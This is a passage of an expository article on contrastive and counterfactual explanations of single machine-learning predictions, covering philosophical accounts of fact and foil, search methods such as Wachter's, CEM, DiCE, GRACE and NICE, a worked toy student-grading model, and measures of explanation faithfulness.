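# Contrastive explanations of individual predictions and their faithfulness to the model

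## What a contrastive explanation of one prediction is

A contrastive explanation gives a reason why one thing happened rather than another. In machine learning, it usually explains a single output of a trained model, such as why a bank's model put an applicant in the high-risk group rather than the low-risk one. The explanation normally names a few properties of the case that, if changed, would have led to the other result. Philosophers of science developed the idea, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, as an account of what people want when they ask "why?" Computer scientists later adopted it when they needed short answers about models too large to read.

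A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. The properties of an input that it works from are its features, and the single input whose prediction someone wants explained is the instance. An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, shows how these fit together. Suppose a college predicts who will pass a course from three yes-or-no features:

- x1: the student attends regularly
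- x2: the student hands in homework
- x3: the student passed the midterm

The model predicts "pass" if (x1 and x2) or x3, and "fail" otherwise. Of the eight possible records, five lead to "pass" and three to "fail". One student, with the record (1,0,0), comes to class but does not hand in homework and did not pass the midterm. The model predicts that she will fail, and her instructor wants to know why.

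*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) distinguishes global explanations, which interpret how a model behaves across data points, from local ones, which interpret an individual prediction. For the invented model, the rule is a global explanation. A local explanation concerns only the student (1,0,0). Homework matters to this student's prediction but not to that of a student who passed the midterm, because the model predicts "pass" for that student either way.

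### Fact and foil

On the contrastive view, a question like "Why did the model predict 'fail'?" is usually shorthand. Someone who asks "Why P?" mostly wants to know "Why P rather than Q?", where P, the fact, is what happened and Q, the foil, is an alternative that did not. Speakers leave the foil out because it is clear from context, and this works well enough unless two people have different foils in mind.

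In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of explaining why Elmo drank the water. "Because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the foil is that he drank nothing, but not if the foil is that he drank tea, since tea would have quenched his thirst just as well. "Because he hates tea" explains why he drank water rather than tea, but not why he drank anything at all. Both answers can be true, but which one explains his choice depends on the foil.

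In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock food. The two do not disagree about the causes, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it came to India rather than to other countries. Khalifa, another philosopher, makes the same point with a student named Jane. Explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry requires a very different answer from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

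Jacovi and Goldberg report from the social sciences that explaining an outcome against every foil at once overloads the listener in the great majority of cases, so people choose some of the possible foils, often without saying which. The problem is milder with a classifier, because the foils are the other classes and a program can ask the user to pick one. In one of their examples, a classifier had labeled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. With "business" as the foil, their procedure found that the body of the article would have been classified correctly without the title, and that any one of the title words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change the prediction to science and technology.

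### The Difference Condition

Once the foil is fixed, we still need to decide what counts as an answer. A good answer need not show that P ruled Q out, so the simplest proposal, to explain P and then point out that it ruled Q out, is too narrow. In Lipton's counterexample, Smith has paresis, a disease that follows from untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, even though Smith's paresis did nothing to protect Jones.

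David Lewis proposed that the explainer should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, he said he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice.

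Lipton himself proposes that the answer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Later writers call this the Difference Condition. The Monash invitation explains the choice of Monash over Oxford only if Oxford sent none. Similarly, thirst doesn't answer the tea question, because Elmo would have been thirsty in either case.

Lipton acknowledges that the condition leaves some questions open. He does not define "corresponds". Cambridge sent Lewis no invitation either, and that is obviously the wrong absence to cite, but Lipton would like a principled account of why. The condition also works best when there are two actual cases to compare, and some questions involve only one. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, though there is no second thermometer. He also grants that fact and foil seldom differ in a single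 cause, but he does not say what an explanation should include when there are several differences. Of these gaps, the last matters most for the student with two zeros in her record.

The computer scientist Tim Miller turned the condition into a formal definition. He uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that gives its value from theirs. Setting a variable to a different value lets one calculate what follows. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" then roughly pairs values that are part of a cause of P in the actual situation with different values of the same variables that would be part of a cause of Q in a changed situation. A classifier is easily described as such a model, with the features as the variables and the prediction rule as the equation.

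Miller built on a definition of explanation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, point out that Halpern has since modified that definition, presumably because the original gave counterintuitive results in many standard examples. Borner has observed that the modified version may also go wrong. The choice of version does not affect the idea of a pair of differing values, but it may affect what counts as an explanation in a particular case.

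### A question, an altered record and a classmate

Writers on explanation often merge a contrastive question with a counterfactual example, and both with a comparison between two real people.

The contrastive question is a request to explain why the model predicted "fail" rather than "pass". A counterfactual example is a piece of data, an altered copy of the instance for which the model gives a different prediction. The record (1,0,1) is a counterfactual example for this student because it is her record with the midterm changed, and the model predicts "pass" for it. Someone can use that record to answer the question, but other records would also work, and the record itself does not include a reason why the model predicted "fail" for the original. A comparison between real people uses someone else's unaltered record.

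Lučić notes the debate over whether "contrastive" and "counterfactual" mean the same thing, then uses the words interchangeably. This does little harm in the thesis because its algorithms mostly produce altered inputs. Miller's terms don't help a newcomer either. He calls a question counterfactual when the foil is hypothetical ("why P rather than Q?") and bi-factual when both things happened ("why P here but Q there?"). In his usage, a counterfactual question is one kind of contrastive question, and a counterfactual example can at most be used in answering it.

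*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate computational problem for each of the two kinds of question. For two actual instances, a solution consists of a statement true of one instance, a contrasting statement true of the other, and a context that both instances share. Each statement together with the context must guarantee the prediction for its own instance. The solution must be as short as possible, with ties broken in favor of the largest shared context.

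To apply the definition to the invented model, we can compare the student with a classmate whose record is (1,1,0) and for whom the model predicts "pass". The difference is homework, and the shared context is that both attend and neither passed the midterm. If we instead compare her with a classmate whose record is (0,0,1), who never comes to class and hands in no homework but did pass the midterm, the difference is the midterm, and the shared context is that neither hands in homework. Her record and the model's rule are the same in both comparisons, but the feature that accounts for the difference changes with the classmate.

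When the input contains only one instance, it doesn't specify what to contrast that instance with. Geibinger and colleagues let the solver choose the contrast by looking for a short solution or a small change to the instance. Other search methods choose differently. Logicians have defined exactly which sets of features can change a prediction, but a person or a program always has to choose the contrast.

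Lipton offers an explanation for why people confuse the real person with the hypothetical one. He argues that when people ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, they are often interested only in Smith, and want to know what would have been different about him if he had stayed healthy. Answering that question means reasoning from a later event back to its earlier conditions, and such questions tend to have no definite answer. If a match had not lit, for example, we can't tell whether anyone would still have struck it. Comparing Smith with Jones makes the question more definite. Similarly, if the model had predicted "pass" for the student, her record would have been one of five, but the supposition doesn't determine which. Comparing her with a classmate narrows the five to one, but the answer then depends on who the classmate is.

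Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, holds that asking why Jones is sick when Smith is not is very different from asking why Jones is sick rather than healthy. He considers only contrasts of the second kind, where fact and foil exclude each other. His caution seems right for predictions, because the two questions can have different answers even in a model with three features.

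### Is every explanation contrastive?

Some philosophers claim that all explanation is contrastive, even when nobody mentions a foil. Khalifa counts himself among them. They often cite questions that are misunderstood because the foil is left unstated. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other establishments, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the claim to software. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction, do not require the user to specify a foil, but in their view each method has one built in. LIME's foil is the whole collection of altered inputs it uses to approximate the model, which users are unlikely to think of unprompted.

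Opponents of contrastivism give the example of someone who sees copper burn green and asks why there is a green flame, without wondering about yellow flames or no flame. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is simply "no green flame here". Gijsbers finds this ad hoc, because the contrast between P and not-P excludes nothing that logic did not already exclude. Michael Strevens argues further, in Shan's reconstruction in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, that explaining why P rather than not-P requires also explaining why not-P failed to occur, which explaining P does not require. On this argument, the two questions differ, and the contrastivist has misread the question "why P?". Shan does not think this decisive, since a contrastivist may choose some foil other than not-P.

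Lipton gives contrastivists a good argument of their own. Explaining "P rather than Q" is often easier than explaining P, which would be impossible if it meant explaining P and then something more. Lipton's taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. In Gijsbers's sharper example, a man who keeps sticking a knife into his own hand says that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he uses the knife rather than the fire, but leaves unexplained why he stabs himself.

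Gijsbers responds by treating contrastive explanations as fragments of full ones. A full, non-contrastive explanation of P would give everything that made a difference to P, and a foil Q picks out the part that made the difference between P and Q. He concedes that nobody can give a full explanation of a real event, because it would have to include the event's entire causal history. Shan argues from this that if no one ever gives a non-contrastive explanation, and if everyday explanations involve several contrasts at once, it is doubtful that the distinction still helps anyone analyse explanation.

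That complaint is fair for events in the world, but it has much less force for classifiers, because a prediction has a complete explanation at the level of its features. The student is predicted to fail because she did not pass the midterm, which would have been enough by itself, and because her attendance counts only together with homework, which she does not hand in. This explanation includes everything that bears on the prediction, and its only foil is "not fail". So the claim that all explanation is contrastive is either false of this model or true in a sense too weak to be useful. A large model also has a complete explanation, in its parameters, but no instructor could read it. For such a model, Gijsbers's fragments are all that anyone will get, and it is fair to ask whether a given fragment is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model does on the instance.

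The invented model also shows the limits of foils. Elmo's questioner could choose tea or nothing as the foil, and that choice determined which answer was good. The instructor has no such choice because the model has only two classes. "Fail rather than pass" is the same contrast as "fail rather than not fail", which doesn't narrow down the explanation. The instructor also can't pick another foil, as Shan suggests a contrastivist could, without bringing in another student.

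The instructor has a fact and a foil, but still no short answer. She could read the whole rule when it has three features, but with three hundred she would have to rely on a few that some method had selected. Selecting them is awkward even with three. The student has not handed in her homework or passed the midterm. Her attendance is already sufficient, but without it, handing in the homework would not change the prediction. Which of these features should the explanation include?

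## How explanation methods choose which features to change

Most methods choose which features to change by searching. A program makes altered copies of the instance, runs them through the model and looks for a copy that gets a different prediction with only a small alteration. The explanation then names the features in which that copy differs from the instance. The model determines which copies get a different prediction, but the method's designer decides how to measure the size of an alteration. When several copies would work, that measure determines which features the explanation names.

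### Searching by distance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, set out the search in a form that many later methods adapt. Let x be the instance, x′ an altered copy, f(x′) the model's output for the copy, and y′ the output that the user asked about. The program looks for the copy that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared difference shrinks to zero as the copy's output approaches the target, and the distance d grows as the copy moves away from the instance. The number λ sets the weight of the squared difference relative to the distance. The program solves the problem with a small λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves again until the copy's output is close enough to y′.

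Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation. This measure of spread is the median of how far people's values lie from the feature's median. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance when the feature varies a lot from person to person than when it hardly varies.

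Penalizing absolute rather than squared changes also affects which features the search changes. A squared penalty is half as large for two changes of 1 as for a single change of 2, so the search tends to spread small changes over many features. An absolute penalty is the same in both cases, and the answers tend to be sparse, meaning they change few features.

Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. One of the five had a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and three distance measures gave three answers:

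- plain squared differences: a GPA of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6
- squared differences, each divided by the feature's standard deviation: a GPA of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1
- absolute differences, each divided by the median absolute deviation: an unchanged GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 34.9

The unscaled distance produced an impossible GPA of 8.4 because a point of GPA added as much to the distance as a point on the exam, although exam scores cover a much wider range. So for the same network and student, the explanation suggests changing either the grades or the exam score, depending on the scaling.

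The explanation also depends on which values the search allows. The dataset records race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in the sample, the resulting counterfactual changed their race to white and raised their exam score. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, so they would not learn from it that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

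Chance also affects which features change. The program improves the copy in small steps and can get stuck at a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They also suggest showing people the different minima as alternatives, in which case the random starting points partly determine which alternatives people see.

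### A search by hand

The invented student model is small enough to search completely. Of the five records that lead to "pass", two differ from the student's own record, (1,0,0), in a single feature. One differs in homework and the other in the midterm, so they tie when ranked by number of changes.

Weights based on the standard deviation can break the tie. For a yes-or-no feature, the standard deviation depends only on the share of students with a "yes". The median absolute deviation can't be used here because it is zero when more than half of a class has the same value for a yes-or-no feature, and the formula would then divide by zero.

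In a hypothetical class A, 80% of students attend regularly, 50% hand in homework and 10% passed the midterm. The standard deviations are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing 1 by each gives the penalty for changing that feature, which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for attendance, 2 for homework and about 3.3 for the midterm. In class B, 80% attend, 90% hand in homework and 50% passed the midterm, so the penalties for homework and the midterm swap.

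| Altered record | Features changed | Number of changes | Cost in class A | Cost in class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | homework | 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| (1,0,1) | midterm | 1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| (1,1,1) | homework, midterm | 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| (0,0,1) | attendance, midterm | 2 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| (0,1,1) | all three | 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The instructor receives different explanations for the same student and the same model when only the student's classmates differ. In class A, the explanation is that the student would have passed if she had handed in homework. In class B, it is that she would have passed if she had passed the midterm.

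The table also shows the effect of λ. If "pass" counts as 1 and "fail" as 0, leaving the record unchanged misses the target by 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. In class A, the smallest penalty for a successful change is 2, so the search returns the original record when λ is below 2 and the homework record when λ is above 2.

The instructor might object that the midterm is over and forbid changes to it, which amounts to giving it an infinite cost. The answer would then be homework in both classes. This restriction is sensible, but it comes from her knowledge of the calendar, not from the model.

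### What must be present and what must be absent

The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) explains a prediction in two parts. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for a pertinent positive, a minimal part of the input that is sufficient for the prediction, and a pertinent negative, a minimal addition that must be absent for the prediction to hold. They tried the method on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity. Closing the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, for example, can turn it into a 9, so the blank space there is part of why the image shows a 4.

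To find a pertinent negative, CEM searches for an addition δ to the instance x that minimizes

c · F(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

Each term has its own job:

- F is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It falls as another class overtakes the original one, and stops falling once the lead reaches a set margin. The constant c sets its weight.
- ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. This is the sparsity penalty, which pushes small changes to exactly zero. A larger β leaves fewer features in the explanation.
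- ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, which keeps any single change from becoming very large.
- AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the gap between the altered input and its reconstruction indicates how unrealistic the alteration is. The constant γ sets how much that counts.

The search for a pertinent positive uses similar penalties, but it keeps only some of what is present in the instance, sets the rest to "absent", and requires that the model still predict the original class.

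Both searches need a baseline, a value for each feature that counts as absence. In an image of a digit, this is the blank background. In a student's record, the baseline is less obvious, and the choice can determine the explanation. If we take 0 as absence in the invented model, homework and the midterm are each a pertinent negative for the student, because adding either one changes "fail" to "pass". Her pertinent positive is empty, because the model already predicts "fail" for the blank record (0,0,0).

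If the college had instead recorded the same facts as problems (misses class, hands in no homework, did not pass the midterm), her record would be (0,1,1). The pertinent positive would then be the missing homework together with the midterm, because the model predicts "fail" when both problems are present and neither is enough alone. There would be no pertinent negative, because adding the one remaining problem can't help her pass. The relabeling moves the whole explanation from the pertinent negative to the pertinent positive, even though the student and the model's predictions are the same.

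CEM also does not fix the foil in advance. F compares the original class with whichever other class scores highest, so a user with a particular foil in mind may get an explanation about a different one.

*Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022) describes pertinent negatives as features that must be absent to maintain the prediction, and contrasts CEM with methods that look for a different prediction. This definition is consistent with the search above, which succeeds only when the prediction changes, because the definition refers to the original record and the search tests an altered one. The model predicts "fail" for the original record. Adding a midterm pass changes the prediction to "pass", which shows that the midterm pass had to be absent for the model to predict "fail". The altered record is a counterfactual example, and the pertinent negative is the difference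 between it and the original.

The absence of a feature can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient. The model predicts "fail" only if the student has neither passed the midterm nor handed in homework, but a search with a strong sparsity penalty reports only one of these absences.

### Asking for several answers

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, deals with ties by returning several counterfactual examples. The user chooses how many. In the version that Swamy and colleagues give, the program chooses the whole set together by minimizing

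average prediction loss + λ₁ · average distance − λ₂ · diversity

The prediction loss measures how far each example's prediction is from the desired one. The distance term, usually called proximity, keeps the examples close to the instance. The diversity term is subtracted, so examples that differ from one another lower the total. The diversity term is a determinant, a single number calculated from the examples' pairwise similarities, and it is zero if two examples are identical.

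Suppose we ask for two examples for the student. Let the distance between two records be the number of features in which they differ, and let their similarity s be 1/(1 + distance). For two examples, the determinant is 1 − s². The homework record (1,1,0) and the midterm record (1,0,1) differ in two features, so their similarity is 1/3 and their diversity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Each differs from the student's record in one feature. With moderate weights, the method chooses this pair, and the instructor sees both routes to a "pass".

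The records (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) are a slightly more diverse pair. They differ in all three features, which gives a diversity of 15/16, or about 0.94, but their average distance from the student is 1.5 rather than 1. If λ₂ is more than about ten times λ₁, DiCE will choose this pair, and one of its two suggestions will be to pass the midterm and stop coming to class. The model does predict "pass" for that record, but dropping attendance contributes nothing to the result. DiCE includes that change only to make the two examples less alike. The features DiCE shows therefore depend on the distance measure, the number of examples and the balance between proximity and diversity.

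### Drawing up a shortlist first

The sparsity penalty in CEM discourages long explanations but doesn't limit their length. *GRACE* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) limits how many features can change. Its method minimizes the distance between the instance and an altered copy under four conditions: the copy must get a different prediction, at most K features may change, no two changed features may share more than a certain amount of information, and every value must be possible for its feature. For example, an age must be a positive whole number.

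GRACE chooses features before changing them. It ranks them by how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each, or by the weights of a simple model fitted to training examples near the instance. It then goes down the ranking and removes any feature that is too easy to predict from one it has already kept. In a spam filter, for instance, the frequency of "!!!" adds little to an explanation that already mentions the frequency of "!". Finally, GRACE tries to change the prediction by altering the top feature alone, then the top two, and so on up to K features. The ranking therefore mostly determines which features change, while the distance mainly affects how far they move. GRACE also picks the foil, choosing the class whose boundary is nearest to the instance.

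The rule against overlapping features has a drawback for the instructor. If almost everyone who hands in homework also passes the midterm, GRACE will drop whichever of the two features ranks lower, so no explanation can mention both. But the model uses both, and this student is one of the few who could do one without the other.

Le and colleagues tested GRACE on eleven datasets with between 5 and 216 features, allowing at most five changes. It changed about 2.5 features or fewer on average. By comparison, on the largest dataset, the nearest training example with a different class differed from the instance in about 204 of 216 features. With so few changes, only about 80% of GRACE's altered copies changed the prediction. Raising the limit K increased that percentage but made the explanations longer.

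In a user study, Le and colleagues gave people one breast cancer prediction and asked them to edit the patient's values until the model changed its diagnosis. People who had read GRACE's explanation succeeded 75% of the time, against 16% for people who had read one from LIME, which scores features. But GRACE's explanation practically contains the solution, since it lists which two values to lower and by how much. The study therefore shows that people can follow such a statement, but not that they understand the model better in other cases.

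Minimal Counterfactual-LIME (MC-LIME) applies a similar two-stage idea to students. Cohausz explains in *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction* that LIME generates random records around the instance, obtains the model's prediction for each, gives nearby records more weight, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The features with the largest weights in that model form the explanation. An adviser can see from it which features push a student toward dropping out, but not what would have to change to alter the prediction.

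MC-LIME starts with the features that LIME scored as raising the risk of dropping out and changes them one at a time. If no single change works, it tries all pairs, then all groups of three, and so on. It flips yes-or-no features, tries every value of a categorical feature, and moves a count one standard deviation toward the average. If several sets of the same size work, it can choose the one that changes the predicted probability the most, whereas Wachter's method uses distance to break ties. For the student in the invented model, distance would select whichever change is smaller, the one to homework or the one to the midterm. If the model gave probabilities, MC-LIME would select the change that makes a "pass" more certain.

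Since MC-LIME searches only LIME's list, it can't find features that LIME missed. Cohausz tested this on artificial data with 26 yes-or-no features whose effects she had set. The model predicted that 318 of 1,000 test students would drop out, and for 302 of them, changing one feature was enough to reverse the prediction. But two of the features affected dropping out only in combination, and LIME never listed either of them, so MC-LIME could not use them in its explanations. In one case, MC-LIME reversed a prediction by changing a feature that had no effect on dropping out in the data, presumably because the model had learned a chance pattern. If so, the explanation was still faithful to the model.

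She then used records from a first-year computer science course at the University of Mannheim, covering 1,738 registrations between 2010 and 2020. The model predicted that 26 students in the test set would drop out. One change was enough to reverse the prediction for 14 of them, two students needed two changes, and the remaining ten needed three or more. The changes that worked included taking the exam on the earlier date and being a different age. Students can't change their age, but Cohausz argues that a university might use this information to design support for older students.

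### Borrowing from real students

All the searches described so far can produce records that belong to no actual student. The WhatIf method avoids this by searching the data for records that received the desired prediction and choosing those closest to the instance. It measures closeness with the Gower distance, which scales each numerical difference by the feature's range and counts a categorical feature as either same or different. The chosen records are realistic because they come from real students, but they tend to differ from the instance in many features at once.

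Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations (NICE) starts from a real neighbor and copies its values into the instance step by step until the prediction changes. One version chooses each step to keep the number of changes small, and another to keep the distance small. Suppose the only passing student in the data has the record (0,1,1), someone who skips class but does everything else. WhatIf would return that record and change all three of our student's features. NICE could stop after copying either the homework or the midterm value, so it changes fewer features, but the two options are again tied.

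Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations (MOC) scores altered records separately on whether they reach the desired prediction, how close they are to the instance, how few features they change and how closely they resemble the data. It doesn't fix weights for these scores in advance. It keeps each record unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The person reading the results then has to make the trade-off between the scores.

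In *The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, Cavus and Kuzilek compared these methods on data from one science and technology course at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. They included only the 1,108 students who had not withdrawn and had submitted every assignment. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, used 14 features, such as earlier marks and clicks on quizzes and discussion forums, to predict whether each student would pass the last assignment. Its accuracy was 90%. The comparison covers the 12 students it predicted would fail.

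| | MOC | NICE (distance) | NICE (sparsity) | WhatIf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual examples | 191 | 39 | 19 | 120 |
| Features changed, on average | 1.62 | 1.95 | 1 | 8.69 |
| Distance from the student | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Distance from real data | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gap to the desired prediction | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cavus and Kuzilek recommend the sparsity version of NICE, which changed one feature, and advise against WhatIf, which changed almost nine. Most of the results in the table follow from how the methods were designed. The sparsity version of NICE aims to change few features, and WhatIf returns real records, so its distance from real data is zero. Scoring methods on their own objectives can confirm that they work as intended, but it doesn't show which objective should matter to an instructor.

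The figure for WhatIf also conflicts with the description of the study. Cavus and Kuzilek write that they held eight features constant, including gender, region, disability and earlier marks. That leaves six that could change, so an average of 8.69 changes is impossible unless WhatIf ignored the restriction. They also found no statistically significant difference between MOC and the distance version of NICE (p = 0.115) and suggest that the two might be interchangeable. But the study used 12 students, with many examples for each, so this result is weak evidence that there is no difference.

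Their follow-up, *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (Cavus and Kuzilek, 2024), examined data balancing, which takes place before any explanation is generated. Fewer students fail than pass, and a model that learns from such data tends to predict "pass" too often. Developers correct for this by removing some passing students (undersampling), duplicating failing ones (oversampling), creating artificial failing students (SMOTE), or penalizing errors about failing students more heavily. Cavus and Kuzilek compared these four corrections with the original data, using 2,296 students from another Open University course and 42 features, each a weekly count of clicks. They trained two random forests for each of the five options, one with default settings and one with tuned settings, and the ten models had accuracies between 77% and 84%.

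Balancing the training data changed which students received an explanation. With default settings, WhatIf produced 2,910 examples for the model trained on the original data, 4,050 after undersampling and 2,370 after oversampling. Cavus and Kuzilek attribute such differences to the number of students for whom each model predicted "fail". In the first study, WhatIf gave ten examples per student. If it also gave ten here, the three models predicted failure for 291, 405 and 237 students.

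Both versions of NICE scored well under every form of balancing. MOC, which had come close to NICE with 14 features, did much worse with 42. It also returned between about 16,000 and 38,000 examples per model, far too many to read. The conclusion of the follow-up nevertheless states that MOC produced more plausible and sparser examples, which contradicts the results section. The results section is more reliable because it describes the measurements condition by condition. According to those results, NICE again ranked above WhatIf on a second course, but MOC no longer performed well.

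### Turning altered records into scores

An altered record is awkward to compare with the list of scores, one per feature, that an attribution method like LIME produces. Researchers therefore often convert the altered record into feature scores. Swamy and colleagues did this to compare five explanation methods on predictions about students in five online courses, and found that the methods largely disagreed. For CEM, they took the size of the change in each feature between the student's record and the pertinent negative, multiplied it by the feature's standard deviation, and rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1. For DiCE, they used the software's built-in function, which counts how often each feature changes across the examples.

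The conversion discards the direction of the change. If one student would have passed by spending two more hours on videos and another by spending two fewer, both get the same score for video time. An instructor who sees a high score would probably assume that more is better.

It also discards information about which changes belong together. Suppose a classmate has the record (0,0,0), meaning he doesn't attend, hand in homework or pass the midterm. He can reach a "pass" by passing the midterm, or by both attending and handing in homework. If DiCE returns these two examples, each feature changes in one of them and gets a score of 0.5. But passing the midterm would be enough by itself, while attendance or homework alone would not change the prediction. The instructor could conclude from the equal scores that persuading him to come to class is as useful a first step as any other.

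Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use more of the information that a search produces. They generate 50 altered records that change the prediction and 50 that don't. For each feature, they estimate how its values are distributed in the two groups and calculate

1 − (area under the lower of the two curves ÷ area under the higher)

at every point along the scale. The score is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A feature scores highly if its values in the successful records differ from those in the unsuccessful ones. This takes failed attempts into account, which a count of changes does not. The scores depend on a random search, however, and when Conti and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times for the same instance, they varied more than DiCE's.

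The score still has no direction and still treats features one by one. For example, a model might predict "pass" whenever a student's hours of reading and hours of practice are both high or both low. Among randomly altered records, each feature would have the same mix of high and low values in the successful and unsuccessful groups. Both features would therefore score close to 0, although together they completely determine the prediction.

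## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on the instance. Researchers measure this in many ways, and two measures can give different results for which of two explanations is more faithful. Even in the invented student model, the midterm is a more faithful explanation for "fail" than homework by one common measure, but the two are equally faithful by another.

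### Faithful, convincing, accurate and true

A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. For the student with the record (1,0,0), the model predicts "fail" whether or not she attends, so an explanation that attributes the prediction to attendance is unfaithful. An instructor who has watched many students gradually stop attending a course may still readily believe it.

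Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlighted words match the words that people would highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that matching human highlights is the wrong goal, because someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. They imagine a classifier in which a selector picks a few words from a film review and a predictor, which receives only those words, classifies the review as positive or negative. The selector has learned to imitate human highlights, but it has also learned that the word "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews. When a positive review contains "Iran", the selector passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the prediction, but a reader would conclude that the classifier had given too much weight to one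 word of criticism.

That highlight is faithful by the usual standard, since the predictor saw nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained separate classifiers to guess the decisions of such two-stage models from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, the best classifier scored 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

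*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports experiments on models that could rely on a planted shortcut. Some training methods made the explanations more plausible but improved their faithfulness less consistently. One method made the models more robust when the shortcut changed but made their explanations less faithful. So a developer can't infer faithfulness from plausibility or robustness.

One way to catch a plausible but empty explanation is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this test to argue that a check is useful only if the explanation could fail it. Some popular methods fail this test. *What Makes a Good Explanation* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes many reports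 of explanations for image classifiers that hardly respond to the model's weights.

Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If the student passes the course, the prediction was wrong, but it is still true that the model predicted "fail" because she had neither handed in homework nor passed the midterm. A faithful explanation does not need to identify what causes students to pass or fail. "Handing in homework would change the prediction" describes the model's rule, and it can be true even if handing in homework would not change her result.

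### Three measures and one student

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three well-known measures. All three use s, the score the model gives to the class it predicted for the instance x. The first two apply to an explanation that names a set of features R, and the third applies to an attribution φ, which gives each feature a score.

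- **Sufficiency loss** = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). A low value is good, because the named features alone then support the prediction. Many papers call this measure simply "sufficiency".
- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with R removed). A high value is good, because the prediction then depends on the named features.
- **Infidelity** = the average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Here I is a randomly chosen change, which we subtract from the instance. Multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding up the results gives φ · I, the drop in s that the attribution predicts. The rest is the drop that actually occurs, so a low value is good.

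In a text, one can remove a word by deleting it. A student's record always has some value for attendance, so "removed" needs a definition. Suppose that we draw each removed feature at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely, and take s to be the probability that the model predicts "fail". For the student (1,0,0), s(x) is 1, and the scores are:

| Features named | Sufficiency loss | Comprehensiveness |
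|---|---|---|
| attendance | 3/4 | 0 |
| homework | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| midterm | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| homework, midterm | 0 | 3/4 |
| all three | 0 | 5/8 |

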